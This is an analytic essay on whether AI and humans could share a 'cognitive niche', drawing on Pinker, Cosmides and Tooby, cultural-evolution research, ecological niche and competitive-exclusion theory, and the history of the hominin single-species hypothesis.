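On this view, science and mathematics are by-products of abilities that people had long used to stay alive. To enter the niche Pinker describes, an AI would have to use its reasoning to obtain whatever keeps its own lineage going, so proving theorems would not by itself be enough.

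Pinker illustrates the niche with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, fanned smoke into it, and sealed the other exits when they saw smoke coming out. They dug several holes but missed the burrow. One man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened through the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker points out that the hunters had inherited some of these techniques and improvised others.

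The hunt combines the three abilities that Pinker thinks evolved together: technical know-how, cooperation among people who aren't related, and grammatical language. Each makes the other two more valuable. Language lets a person teach a skill in a few seconds and still have it afterwards. Because sharing a skill this way takes so little effort and may help the learner so much, it suits the kind of exchange in which people repay favours over time. Cooperation in turn makes language more useful, since nobody gains by sharing information with an enemy.

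Pinker uses fishing to explain why knowledge is easy to share. Someone who teaches another person to fish can still fish, while someone who gives away a fish no longer has it. Economists call goods like knowledge nonrival. But teaching doesn't increase the supply of fish, so if fish are scarce, teaching a second lineage to catch them creates competition.

### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

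Leda Cosmides and Tooby later asked what kind of mind this way of life requires. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2001), they distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence solves a particular problem that a species has faced repeatedly. A desert ant that has wandered far in search of food can walk straight back to its nest, but the system that guides it can't do much else. Humans have dedicated systems too, such as the one that corrects our vision for natural changes in light, so that a banana looks yellow both at noon and at sunset. The correction fails under the sodium lamps in car parks, because our ancestors never encountered that kind of light.

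Improvisational intelligence uses facts that hold only locally or temporarily. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of !Kung San hunters in southern Africa, who tip their arrows with a poison found in the larvae of one local beetle. Evolution couldn't have built a dedicated system for this, because the connection between beetles and arrows doesn't hold across the whole range of the species or over enough generations.

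Cosmides and Tooby thought this kind of intelligence was very hard to evolve. A more general system has more possibilities to search through, and their number soon becomes unmanageable. Local facts also become dangerous where they don't apply. Someone who knows that the mushrooms here are edible could die from eating mushrooms picked three miles away. Their tentative solution was a mind that combines many dedicated systems, which narrow the search, with ways of recording where and when each piece of information holds.

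They concluded that only one lineage in four billion years had met the conditions for such a mind to evolve. They explained this by the difficulty of entering the niche. They didn't argue that the first lineage to enter keeps others out, so their conclusion doesn't by itself support the single-niche claim.

The difficulties they describe may also matter less to engineers, who can train an AI on solutions that people have already found. The AI would still have to keep track of where each fact applies, and there would be a great many facts if it were trained on writing from all over the world.

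Stout and Hecht (2017), discussing why cumulative culture is so rare, point out a weakness in this type of explanation. If a trait is rare because it depends on an earlier trait, the rarity of the earlier trait still needs explaining. Pinker's answer is that our ancestors happened to have an unusual combination of hands, diet and group life, which made further increases in intelligence worthwhile.

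### The cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that this approach gives too much credit to individual minds. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and causal reasoning. But they think nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of the habitats where foragers live. People manage it by learning from others, and small improvements accumulate over generations.

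Their main example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik Inuit have lived there for almost a thousand years. They made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with sinew thread. They burned seal fat in stone lamps because the island has no trees. To hunt seals in winter, they waited at breathing holes in the ice, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down they had laid over the opening moved.

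Sir John Franklin's expedition became stuck in the ice near King William Island in 1846, with two ships and food for three years. When supplies ran low, the men set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. Boyd and colleagues point out that they had the same natural intelligence as the Netsilik and about two years in which to use it. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew survived two winters on the island from 1903, after he asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds.

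The comparison shows how valuable local knowledge was, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge. Boyd and colleagues describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, and the Netsilik lived there in small groups, so the crews of two ships might have gone hungry even if they had known how to hunt seals.

Their other main case avoids that problem, because the people in it already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, a small isolated population in northwest Greenland. The survivors buried the dead with their possessions, as was the custom. When explorers visited in the 1850s and 1860s, the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few fish although the streams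 were full of char.

In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with these tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. For some forty years they had remembered that such tools existed but had not been able to make them again. This is good evidence that intelligence and a pressing need are sometimes not enough to recover a lost technology, at least in a small population with no surviving examples to copy.

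### What the two sides disagree about

Advocates of the cognitive niche can answer this objection because they have always accepted that people learn from one another. Tooby and DeVore included culture in their account from the start. Cosmides and Tooby say that improvisation needs a lot of relevant information, and they expect it to fail when a situation contains something completely new. On this view, Franklin's men failed because they lacked the information they needed to improvise. In a 2007 paper with Clark Barrett, which Boyd and colleagues quote, Cosmides and Tooby argued that cultural transmission lets many people, over generations, benefit from the effort behind a single discovery, so that knowledge accumulates.

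Boyd and colleagues answer that easy copying doesn't by itself make a population better adapted. Suppose a few people copy and everyone else learns from experience. The copiers do just as well with less effort, so copying spreads. More people then copy from other copiers, and the information they receive is more likely to be out of date or to come from somewhere else. Copying stops spreading when the losses from bad information cancel the benefit of the saved effort. At that point, the population is on average no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

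Culture therefore has to do more than save effort. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it could do so. People can learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from a reasonably good design and improve it slightly, which is much easier than inventing one. And they can copy whoever is most successful. Someone who copies the best bowyer's bow and another hunter's way of attaching the sinew may end up with a better bow than either of theirs, without understanding why it works.

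The two accounts make different predictions about how well people understand their own techniques. If people develop techniques mainly by improvising, they should generally know why a method works and pass on the explanation. Boyd and colleagues cite several cases in which they don't. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different reasons for the rule. Children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the unnecessary steps, while chimpanzees tend to leave them out.

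But one of their own examples shows how hard it is to separate the two processes. In 1824 a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak so that he could fire a gun from it. He tried trailing a line behind it, then attaching a wooden plate modeled on a European ship's rudder, but the line failed and the plate didn't work well. Younger hunters copied him, were embarrassed by their crude versions and hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to keep the kayak steady. Reimer had started by reasoning about causes, but the solution came from these bad copies of his idea, which other hunters refined over the next fifty years.

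*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) later restated the cultural account, proposing that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce better solutions than any single genius. Intelligence can even get in the way. For example, bitter manioc contains cyanide, and amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so a cook who relied on taste might drop a necessary processing step.

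*The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes, against the usual view, that advanced cognition evolved because our ancestors already depended on cultural knowledge. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* (2022) questions whether human minds have any capacities specialised for culture, but accepts that humans could not have spread so widely without cultural knowledge. Boyd and colleagues also agree that flexible cognition matters, so the remaining dispute is mostly about which abilities came first and how much each contributed.

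### Who or what occupies the niche?

What each side thinks occupies the niche matters for the single-niche claim. Cosmides and Tooby put most weight on the individual mind. If improvisation is the criterion, an AI that could solve unfamiliar problems would seem to qualify, whether or not it had learned from people.

But they define intelligence in terms of problems that affect reproduction, and they say the definition doesn't apply directly to artefacts, which don't reproduce themselves. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, they suggest that a machine's intelligence derives from the organisms that built it. An AI would then be part of the human way of life, like a poisoned arrow. They also say their approach covers anything that can reproduce itself and mutate, so an AI could become a separate occupant of the niche if its model family counted as a lineage.

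In Pinker's account, people occupy the cognitive niche together, by cooperating and talking. An AI trained on human language could join that cooperation, perhaps as a partner instead of a rival. Whether the partnership lasted would depend on whether both sides kept gaining from it. Training on human writing doesn't guarantee mutual benefit, because a model can acquire people's know-how without giving the writers anything in return.

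Boyd and colleagues see the niche's occupant as a population that maintains a body of knowledge. An AI trained on human culture is then roughly in Amundsen's position, a newcomer who has learned from people who already know how to live somewhere. What it learns from text would have gaps, because children learn much of what they know by watching and practising, and experts often can't explain what they do.

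The model of copying also suggests that an AI would depend on people to keep its information current if it only recombined human work, but not if it ran its own experiments. People might come to depend on the AI too. If they stopped practising a skill because machines did it for them, they could end up like the Polar Inuit, who remembered kayaks but could not build them.

None of these authors claimed that only one lineage could live this way. Pinker writes that in any ecosystem an organism could overcome others' defences through reasoning and cooperation, and that other species experience weaker forms of the same selection pressures. Boyd and colleagues describe a sharp break between human cultural learning and that of our closest relatives, but they are describing the present. Tooby and DeVore wrote that entering the niche "is a matter of degree", and that chimpanzees, and probably all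 the great apes, have the beginnings of the same abilities.

Tooby and DeVore come close to an exclusion claim in one passage. They suggest that our ancestors' growing cognitive abilities opened up several new niches, and that between two and three million years ago different hominins (members of the human line after it split from the apes) specialised in different ones. Some may have lived mainly on meat and others on tubers. They propose that this variety ended when one branch became so good at improvising that, as a generalist, it outcompeted the specialists in their own niches.

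The single-niche claim predicts the same process for AI. But Tooby and DeVore offered it as a possible explanation of the fossils, in a few sentences and without evidence that the species had competed for the same food. The species that lost in their account were also specialists, whereas modern humans are generalists who can switch foods, tools and habitats within a lifetime. An AI would therefore have to outdo humans across a much wider range of resources.

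## Is the cognitive niche an ecological niche or a metaphor?

None of the main writers on the cognitive niche argued that only one lineage can hold it, but that might still follow if it is a niche in the sense ecologists use. Pinker calls his use of the word a "loose extension" of theirs. Biologists usually identify a niche by a range of environmental variables, such as temperature and altitude, or by a particular combination of other organisms. Pinker identifies the cognitive niche by the chance to exploit an environment by working out what causes what, a chance he thinks any environment offers.

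Pinker doesn't keep to that meaning. When he asks why our ancestors entered the niche and other animals didn't, he treats it as a set of selection pressures that reinforce one another. In his conclusion he defines it by what people do, which is to reason about causes, cooperate, and share knowledge through language. These shifts matter little for his own argument about how the human mind evolved, but they are a bigger problem for the single-niche claim, which needs a niche that two populations can compete for.

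### Plotting the cognitive niche

Hutchinson defined a species' niche by giving each relevant property of the environment an axis and marking the limits between which the species can persist. The opportunity that Pinker calls the cognitive niche exists in every environment, so it has no such limits. Intelligence can't be one of the axes either, because it is a property of the organism rather than the environment.

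Intelligence can, however, move the limits on other axes. Pinker says the Inuit may have evolved some bodily adaptations to the Arctic, but relied much more on parkas, igloos and harpoons to settle it. On Hutchinson's graph, a parka extends the human niche to lower temperatures. Two intelligent lineages could extend their niches in different directions, one into the cold, say, and the other into the desert.

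Morrow (2024) argues in *Niches and Niche Models* that a niche is a relation between a population and its environment, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it belongs to. This makes the objection that intelligence belongs to the organism weaker than it first looks. An ecologist can describe the same niche by saying that a species eats fish or that it needs fish of certain sizes in its surroundings. A bird's beak is part of the bird, but beak size can still be a niche dimension because it affects which foods the bird can eat.

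An advocate of the single-niche claim could therefore treat general cognition as a description of what humans do, and look for the needs that match it. "Eats fish" translates easily into a need for fish, but "reasons about causes" translates into a need for armadillos for the Yanomamö, seals for the Netsilik and oil for an airline. Morrow warns that even for ordinary traits the match is often complicated, and that finding it takes empirical work. For general cognition, the needs change from place to place and decade to decade.

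Her account also allows two species to share a niche without affecting each other. For example, the American robin and the Eurasian blackbird occupy similar ecological positions in different ecosystems. Humans and AI might share a niche in this sense, but we couldn't infer from that whether either could survive.

### Why thinking doesn't exclude anyone

A small model shows what goes wrong when the shared resource is knowledge. Suppose two populations, n₁ and n₂, both grow faster the more they know. Q is the stock of knowledge available to both, b is how much each population gains from it, and d is each population's death rate.

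dn₁/dt = n₁ (b₁Q − d₁)

dn₂/dt = n₂ (b₂Q − d₂)

Using knowledge doesn't deplete Q, so neither population affects the other's growth, and both competition coefficients are zero. Making b₁ a hundred times larger than b₂ would greatly help the first population without harming the second. If Q were food, the model would need a third equation to subtract what each population ate, and a rise in n₁ would lower Q and slow the growth of n₂.

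As written, the equations let both populations grow forever if Q is large enough. Real populations can't, so something else, such as a shortage of food, space or energy, must eventually stop their growth. The two populations can then compete, but only if the same shortage limits both.

Acquiring knowledge uses resources that can run short, even though the knowledge itself can't. Pinker cites data on hunter-gatherers showing that men don't produce as many calories as they eat until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32 and stays high until 45. Each hunter therefore relies on other people's food for years while he learns, and training an AI model uses a great deal of electricity.

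A lineage could also keep its discoveries secret. That might harm a rival badly, but the harm would come from a decision to withhold them, and the rival could undo it by making the same discoveries. The losing *Paramecium* in Gause's tubes had no such remedy, because the food was gone.

### A better candidate for the resource

The single-niche claim becomes much stronger if the resource is everything a lineage can obtain only by outwitting a defence or solving a problem. This would include armadillos in their burrows, tubers that are poisonous until cooked, the energy in uranium, and the income from a technology nobody has developed yet.

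These resources are outside the organism, so they fit Hutchinson's definition. Most of them also run out with use. If one hunter eats an armadillo, another can't. Most other animals can't reach these resources, so the idea that humans hold their own niche makes some sense. A second lineage that could solve the same problems would draw on resources that people have so far had almost to themselves.

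This version gives a good reason to expect competition. But competition would end in exclusion only if all these supplies behaved like a single resource that stayed scarce.

### One resource or many?

Armadillos and uranium belong together on this list only because people need to be clever to get them. Using up one doesn't reduce the supply of the other.

In 1967, MacArthur and Levins found a way to calculate a competition coefficient from the resources that each species uses, which Wakil and Justus (2022), in *The ‘niche’ in niche-based theorizing*, set out in detail. Let U₁ and U₂ be the probabilities that a member of each species uses a given resource in a unit of time. If resources renew themselves quickly, then

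α₁₂ = Σ U₁U₂ / Σ U₁²

where Σ means adding up over all the resources. The top line measures how often members of the two species go after the same thing, and the bottom line how often two members of species 1 do.

Suppose two equally intelligent lineages live on three foods that take some ingenuity to obtain, with these probabilities of use:

| Food | Lineage A | Lineage B |
|---|---|---|
| Nuts | 0.6 | 0.1 |
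| Tubers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shellfish | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The numerator is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21, and the denominator is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The coefficient is therefore 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46, in both directions. With the earlier carrying capacities of 1,000 and 800, both lineages would persist.

Suppose someone replaces the three rows with a single row called "food that takes ingenuity". Both lineages use it with a probability of 1, the coefficient rises to 1, and the lineage with the lower carrying capacity dies out. Neither lineage has changed what it eats, so the exclusion comes entirely from how the table groups the foods.

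The same problem arises for niches in general. Justus points out that the number of niches Charles Elton found depended on how finely he divided a community. Elton could group all carnivores together or separate those that eat small mammals from those that eat insects. Levins and Richard Lewontin later argued that people can divide the world in endlessly many ways, so the idea of an unoccupied niche is meaningless unless one of those divisions is the right one. For competition, at least, a good way to divide resources is by whether using one leaves less of the other. If gathering nuts leaves as many tubers as before, nuts and tubers are separate resources, whatever abilities the gatherer needs.

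A single resource can be broken down into several that different species use. Leibold and Frans, in *Re-revisiting the Niche Concept*, describe a model of microbial metabolism in which an average of 30 species could live on one carbon compound, such as sucrose. Microbes do much of their digestion outside their cells, so other species can feed on the simpler molecules this produces. Laboratory experiments supported the prediction. Adding more compounds raised the number of species only modestly, because different compounds often break down into the same simpler ones. People might likewise live on what an AI economy produced or left over. But the microbes coexist because they can digest one another's by-products, and an AI economy might leave little that people could live on.

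Trade has the opposite effect, because it can make separate resources act more like one. A company that grows rich from uranium can outbid a farmer for land, even though farmers have no use for uranium. Morrow gives the price of bread as an example of something that is not a niche dimension for most nonhumans. It could well be one for people, which supports Moravec's argument about prices.

### When know-how changes the supply

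A lineage that solves problems can keep finding new things to live on. Cooking made poisonous plants edible, and farming increased the food a field could yield. As long as the food supply grows faster than the two populations that use it, neither limits the other and competitive exclusion can't begin.

Growth in the supply may only postpone exclusion, though. In the earlier example with a niche overlap of 0.9, species 2 died out because the fitness ratio was too large. If a discovery doubles both carrying capacities, to 2,000 and 1,600, the ratio is still 1.25 and species 2 still dies out, but from a larger population. The delay could be short, since software that people or other software can copy within minutes might use up a new supply very quickly.

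Discoveries offer more lasting protection when only one lineage can use them. A new variety of wheat may raise the carrying capacity for humans without changing it for AI, since computers don't need food, whereas a cheaper source of electricity benefits both.

Know-how can also reduce the supply, as the extinctions that followed humans' arrival in new habitats suggest. A better spear brings in more meat but doesn't make the animals breed faster. In Tilman's theory, better hunters have a lower R*, so they can make game too scarce to support less skilled hunters. For a resource like this, growing know-how would make exclusion more likely.

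### Niche construction

Pinker says that our ancestors entered the cognitive niche, then corrects "entered" to "constructed". Laland, Kendal and Brown (2007), in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, define niche construction as the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's niches through their metabolism, activities and choices. Beavers, for example, build dams, live in the resulting ponds, and have evolved further adaptations to life in water.

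Biologists used to see niches differently. According to Pocheville (2015), in *The Ecological Niche*, they first thought of the niche as a fixed place that existed before the ecosystem came together, and only later as something that itself needed explaining. Lewontin expressed the older view of evolution in two equations, where O stands for the organism and E for its environment:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

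dE/dt = g(E)

The organism changes in response to the environment, but the environment changes only for reasons of its own. Lewontin replaced the second equation with

dE/dt = g(O, E)

so that each affects the other. This makes it hard to list the available niches in advance. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos has learned to poke insects out from under bark with a cactus spine. Laland and colleagues say this habit favoured a bill that could handle tools, whereas most woodpeckers have a sharp, pointed bill and a long tongue. The finch made a woodpecker-like living possible for itself in a way that nobody could have read off the trees.

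Human culture has had similar effects. People took up dairy farming before genes for digesting milk in adulthood became common, so the farming seems to have created the advantage that spread the genes. In West Africa, yam growers cut clearings in the forest, where water collected and mosquitoes bred. Malaria increased, which favoured a variant of the haemoglobin gene that protects people who carry one copy.

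If humans built their niche over time, AI can't be filling a vacancy that was always there. But niche construction also helps the single-niche claim in one respect. Organisms leave their altered surroundings to their descendants, which Laland and colleagues call ecological inheritance, but other lineages can use those surroundings too. An AI lineage can use the power stations, roads, libraries and markets that people have built, so people have already made much of a niche for AI, even if none existed a thousand years ago.

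The newcomer would then change it. According to Laland and colleagues, mathematical models show that niche construction can maintain a stable mixture of genetic variants where none would otherwise last, and can also destroy one that would otherwise be stable. These results concern genes within a population, but they suggest that niche construction doesn't generally favour either coexistence or exclusion.

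The yam growers also illustrate a danger that has little to do with competition. Malaria increased because the clearings had changed the landscape. A lineage that remade the land or climate to suit machines could likewise make life impossible for people without wanting anything people live on.

In niche construction theory, "niche" has yet another meaning: the sum of the selection pressures on a population (Trappes 2021, *Defining the niche for niche construction*). Pinker uses the word similarly when he describes the cognitive niche as a set of selection pressures. A population doesn't use up selection pressures, so two lineages could both be under pressure to become more intelligent without either leaving less for the other.

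### What anthropologists mean by the human niche

Anthropologists have tried several times to define the human niche. In *The Niche Concept*, Hardesty (1975) suggested applying Hutchinson's idea to the distinctive ways human groups use resources for subsistence, which set them apart as what he called "cultural species". One measure was the number of resources a group lived on.

On Hardesty's approach, herders and fishers who live side by side can have different niches even though they are equally intelligent, which counts against premise 1. If general cognition defined the niche, the two groups would share one, but we couldn't tell from this whether they competed, whereas Hardesty's approach at least considers what each group eats.

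The idea doesn't seem to have produced much agreement. Stutz (2013), in *The Human Niche*, complains that biological anthropologists never kept up a serious discussion of the subject. He says their textbooks define adaptation, speciation and extinction clearly but leave the human niche undefined. In his view, Tooby and DeVore picked out one aspect of the environment to which our genus had adapted. He prefers to study how niches and adaptations change together, and rejects the idea that niches exist before species fill them.

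Stutz also argues that our genus has spent much of the past two million years or so out of equilibrium, because each change in technology or social life created new pressures to adapt. This makes it harder to apply rules that hold at a steady state, such as the one limiting the number of consumers to the number of resources. Constantly changing conditions can prevent competitive exclusion, as they may for plankton, but they can also wipe out a population that would have survived in a stable environment.

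In *Evolving Belief, Evolving Minds*, Fuentes (2022) defines a niche broadly, as the "structural, temporal, and social dynamic in which a species exists". His human niche includes bodies, social groups, local ecology, culture and shared beliefs. He writes that many different populations of the genus *Homo* occupied and shaped this niche over the last million years, and that there were many successful ways of living in it. Researchers disagree about how many species these populations belonged to.

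Fuentes therefore places several populations in one human niche at once, so the phrase "human niche" doesn't imply a single occupant. But his definition is too broad to show that competitors can coexist, because two populations could share a niche in his sense without needing the same food.

### Could ecology do without the niche?

Some philosophers think the problem extends beyond the cognitive niche, because ecologists don't need the word "niche" at all. Justus makes this case partly through a close reading of Gause. When Gause described competition, he wrote of "vacant places" that a growing population could still fill. Justus shows that he meant the difference between the population's present size and its maximum, not empty niches in the sense of unfilled roles in a community. In the tubes where *P. aurelia* grew alone and levelled off at 105 units of volume, a population of 65 would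 have had 40 vacant places, which was room for 40 more units of *P. aurelia*.

Wakil and Justus extend the argument to what ecologists usually count as niche theory. In 1957, MacArthur predicted how common each species would be by picturing the environment as a stick that species break up among themselves. He used the word "niche" five times in the paper, four of them in the names of his hypotheses. Tilman used it four times in his 1982 book on resource competition, always as someone else's label. The formula for the competition coefficient, α₁₂, comes from the probability that two animals go after the same resource. MacArthur and Levins called the width of a species' resource-use curve its "niche breadth", but they didn't explain why they chose their measure of width.

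The two philosophers contrast the niche with fitness, which is also hard to define. In population genetics, the equation for how selection changes a gene's frequency includes the fitness of each genotype, and nobody could calculate the change without it. They find no similar role for the niche in models of competition or niche construction. They conclude that ecologists should abandon the concept, and they cite phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released, as another concept that scientists abandoned.

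Morrow replies to part of this criticism by arguing that the many definitions of the niche are mostly different strategies for modelling the same relation between a population and its environment. No model can include every relevant variable, so we should expect researchers with different purposes to build different models. She acknowledges that this doesn't answer all of Justus's challenges, and she takes no position on whether niches are real things or theoretical constructs.

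Leibold and Frans, who are working ecologists, defend a version of the niche concept that separates what a species needs from what it does to its surroundings. They consider two consumers that share two resources but are each limited mainly by a different one. If each consumer has its greater relative effect on the resource that limits it, both can persist, provided the environment supplies the two resources in suitable amounts. If each mainly uses up the resource that limits the other, whichever arrives first can keep the other out. A single measure of how similar the two species are would not distinguish these two cases.

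The example is useful, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. Justus had already objected to an earlier version of this theory on the grounds that ecologists must model the populations before they can identify the niche, and by then the model has explained what the niche was meant to explain. Leibold and Frans can reasonably answer that a shared concept helps them connect models of competition with studies of food webs and of where species live. That would make the concept convenient for ecologists, though perhaps not necessary.

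Both sides agree that the definition of a niche doesn't by itself imply that only one species can hold it, and this matters more for the single-niche claim than their disagreement does. Justus argues that Hutchinson's niche can't provide a basis for competitive exclusion. Leibold and Frans, who keep the niche concept, insist that the rule against sharing a niche is a separate hypothesis.

Competitive exclusion applies only where the populations and the limiting resource are reasonably well defined. An advocate of the single-niche view therefore can't appeal to it while also arguing that nobody can prove humans and AI don't share a niche because nobody can say precisely what a niche is.

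The mathematics of exclusion doesn't depend on the term "cognitive niche", so someone who believes that AI will displace humans can drop it and argue directly about land or energy. That argument might be sound, but AI's ability to think as people do would no longer be enough to show that it must depend on the same resources.

### What the metaphor explains

The cognitive niche is still a useful metaphor for human evolution because it offers one explanation for many unusual human features. Pinker proposes testing the idea by looking for traces of natural selection in genes that affect intelligence, language or social life. Such traces would suggest that these abilities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but wouldn't show whether a second lineage with the same abilities could have lived alongside them.

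The metaphor also gives a reason to take the arrival of another problem-solving lineage seriously, because that lineage might reach resources that only people could reach until now. Showing that one lineage would displace the other would require knowing how much of each resource they both need, how quickly it renews, and which lineage can manage on less, and measuring intelligence can't provide those figures.

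## Has toolmaking culture ever allowed only one hominin species at a time?

In the decades after the Second World War, some scientists who studied human evolution held that only one hominin species could exist at a time, because culture gave all hominins the same niche. This single-species hypothesis is the only form of the single-niche claim that researchers have been able to test against the past, since two culture-bearing hominin species living at the same time and place would count heavily against it.

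### Mayr's argument

The biologist Ernst Mayr introduced the ecological argument to paleoanthropology at a 1950 symposium in Cold Spring Harbor, New York. He worked mainly on birds, and he opened his paper, *Taxonomic Categories in Fossil Hominids*, by admitting that he had no first-hand knowledge of the field. Specialists had named many genera. Goodrum (2023), in *Reconceiving Paleoanthropology in the Era of the Modern Evolutionary Synthesis*, cites a count of nine that later researchers merged into *Australopithecus* and seventeen that they merged into *Homo*. Mayr reduced them all to three species that he placed in a single line of descent: *Homo transvaalensis* (the small-brained, upright australopithecines), *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, in which he included the Neanderthals.

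Mayr then asked why hominins, unlike other successful mammal families, had not split into many species. In a passage that *The Most Momentous Year in the History of Paleoanthropology* (Tattersall, 2015) quotes at length, he answered that humans had "specialized in despecialization". He meant that material culture let a single species live in so many ways that it filled every niche open to a creature of its kind. Mayr added that humans seemed especially intolerant of competitors. His example was the elimination of the Neanderthals by the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe.

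Mayr was making two different arguments. The first is that if one species already fills every available niche, a population that breaks away has nothing new to specialise in, so no second species forms. The second, intolerance of competitors, matters only if a second species has formed anyway. The Neanderthal example supports neither argument very well, because Mayr counted Neanderthals as *H. sapiens*, so by his own classification one population had replaced another of the same species. He also wrote that humans occupy more niches than any other known animal, whereas the single-niche claim requires them to share just one.

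Hardly anyone in the field objected at the time. The main exception among English speakers was John Robinson, who worked on the South African fossils and thought they included at least two lineages that lived at the same time, one lightly built and one "robust", with massive jaws and cheek teeth. Mayr eventually conceded the point. Tattersall also notes that nobody suggested that intolerance of competitors might be peculiar to *H. sapiens*. If it is, Mayr had treated a trait of one species as a rule for all its relatives.

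### Wolpoff's version

The anthropologist Milford Wolpoff believes he coined the phrase "single species hypothesis" in 1968. He credits the anatomist Franz Weidenreich with first proposing, in the 1940s, that only one hominin species had ever existed at a time, and Mayr with first applying Gause's exclusion principle to the question. Wolpoff developed his own argument for the hypothesis in 1968 and 1971.

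1. Hominins survive by means of culture, including the making and use of tools.
2. Culture can be used to exploit almost any environment, so all hominin species have the same very broad niche.
3. Hominin species that arose in different regions would therefore spread until they met.
4. Once they met, competitive exclusion would most likely leave only one of them.

This argument covers the whole hominin record only if the earliest hominins also depended on culture. Wolpoff saw signs that they did in their upright walking, which left their hands free to carry a tool or weapon at all times, and in their slow maturation, which he thought had evolved because they had so much to learn.

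Loring Brace, Wolpoff's colleague at the University of Michigan, argued that hominins could remain one species across several continents because neighbouring populations exchanged genes and inventions. He thought this exchange led hominins everywhere to pass through the same four stages at about the same time.

If the hypothesis was right, hominins from any one period should differ from each other no more than members of a single species do, after allowing for age, sex and region. Wolpoff therefore put the lightly built and robust australopithecines in one species, and rejected the suggestion that they had adapted to different diets. But the hypothesis was hard to refute with jaw fragments and loose teeth, because a defender could attribute almost any difference in size to males being larger than females.

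### Two skulls from Koobi Fora

By the mid-1970s, expeditions east of Lake Turkana in Kenya had found many fossils that seemed to belong to two kinds of hominin. In *Australopithecus, Homo erectus and the single species hypothesis*, Leakey and Walker (1976) accepted that some of this evidence was weak because the specimens were fragmentary, the geology uncertain or the anatomical differences debatable. They then described what they considered unequivocal *H. erectus* from the Koobi Fora Formation.

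The important comparison was between KNM-ER 3733, a skull of *H. erectus*, and KNM-ER 406, a skull of a robust australopithecine now usually called *Paranthropus boisei*. Sex differences can't easily explain the contrast. The robust skull has a bony crest that anchored huge chewing muscles, like a male gorilla's. But male gorillas have larger brains than females, whereas the crested skull at Koobi Fora held the smaller brain.

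Fossils other than the two skulls make it unlikely that the species overlapped only briefly. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) lists conventional dates for the two species that overlap from about 1.8 to 1.3 million years ago. Its own estimates, which allow for undiscovered fossils, give an overlap of 800,000 years or more. In Hardin's bank, a depositor with an advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point took about 47,000 years to get nearly all the money. If the two hominins had depended on the same limiting resource, the overlap would have been long enough for even a tiny advantage to eliminate one of them.

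Brace revised his view in stages. He had assumed that australopithecines needed tools to survive. After the Koobi Fora finds, Goodrum reports, he accepted one early split in the hominin line and argued that exclusion had worked less well when culture was rudimentary. After researchers described the even older *Australopithecus afarensis*, he decided that australopithecines had lacked culture and probably lived by scavenging, so several local species could have evolved. But he still believed that the line from *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens* had never split.

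This revision was partly reasonable because it still made predictions about later fossils. But Brace had changed his view of which hominins had culture after learning which ones had coexisted, so their coexistence could no longer count against him. Toolmaking also doesn't separate the two groups as neatly as he needed. Stone tools are older than the genus *Homo*, though no other hominin is known to have relied on them as much as *Homo* did.

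### Footprints on the same ground

Bones from one geological formation can be thousands of years apart in age, so they don't prove that two species ever met. Footprints on a single surface come much closer to proving it. *Footprint evidence for locomotor diversity and shared habitats among early Pleistocene hominins* (Hatala, Roach and colleagues, 2024) reports that a surface at Koobi Fora about 1.5 million years old preserves footprints showing two different ways of walking upright.

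The surface has one continuous trackway and three isolated prints. According to Hawks in *When hominins walked in each other's tracks*, the team thinks a large *P. boisei* individual probably made the trackway, and two or three smaller members of *Homo* made the isolated prints. The team inferred the species from the shapes of the prints, so the identification is less secure than it would be for a skull. But they found the same two patterns together at other nearby sites spanning up to 200,000 years.

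In its press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, the team suggests that the two species competed little or not at all, which may have helped them coexist for so long. The footprints show that both used the same habitat, but not what either was looking for there. However, Van Holstein and Foley cite work suggesting that competition between *Homo* and *Paranthropus* in East Africa caused their lower premolars to diverge in shape. If so, the two competed at some stage and became different enough to go on living in the same region.

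An older case comes from Laetoli in Tanzania. *Footprint evidence of early hominin locomotor diversity at Laetoli, Tanzania* compares tracks at two sites dated to 3.66 million years ago and concludes that at least two kinds of hominin, with different feet and gaits, lived there. Nobody has found stone tools that old, so the tracks are stronger evidence against Wolpoff's original version, which covered all hominins, than against a version limited to toolmakers.

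### Where the ecology went wrong

Fossils could disprove the single-species hypothesis without showing which step of the reasoning had failed. In *Hominid paleoecology* (1980), the anthropologist Bruce Winterhalder blamed the use of the exclusion principle, which he argued depends on too many assumptions to settle whether hominin species could coexist. Nearly every change that makes the principle more realistic also reveals some way for competitors to coexist, as plankton and Arctic plants suggest. He added that the principle had developed to explain why communities contain so many species, but supporters of the single-species hypothesis were using it to argue that only one hominin species could exist at a time.

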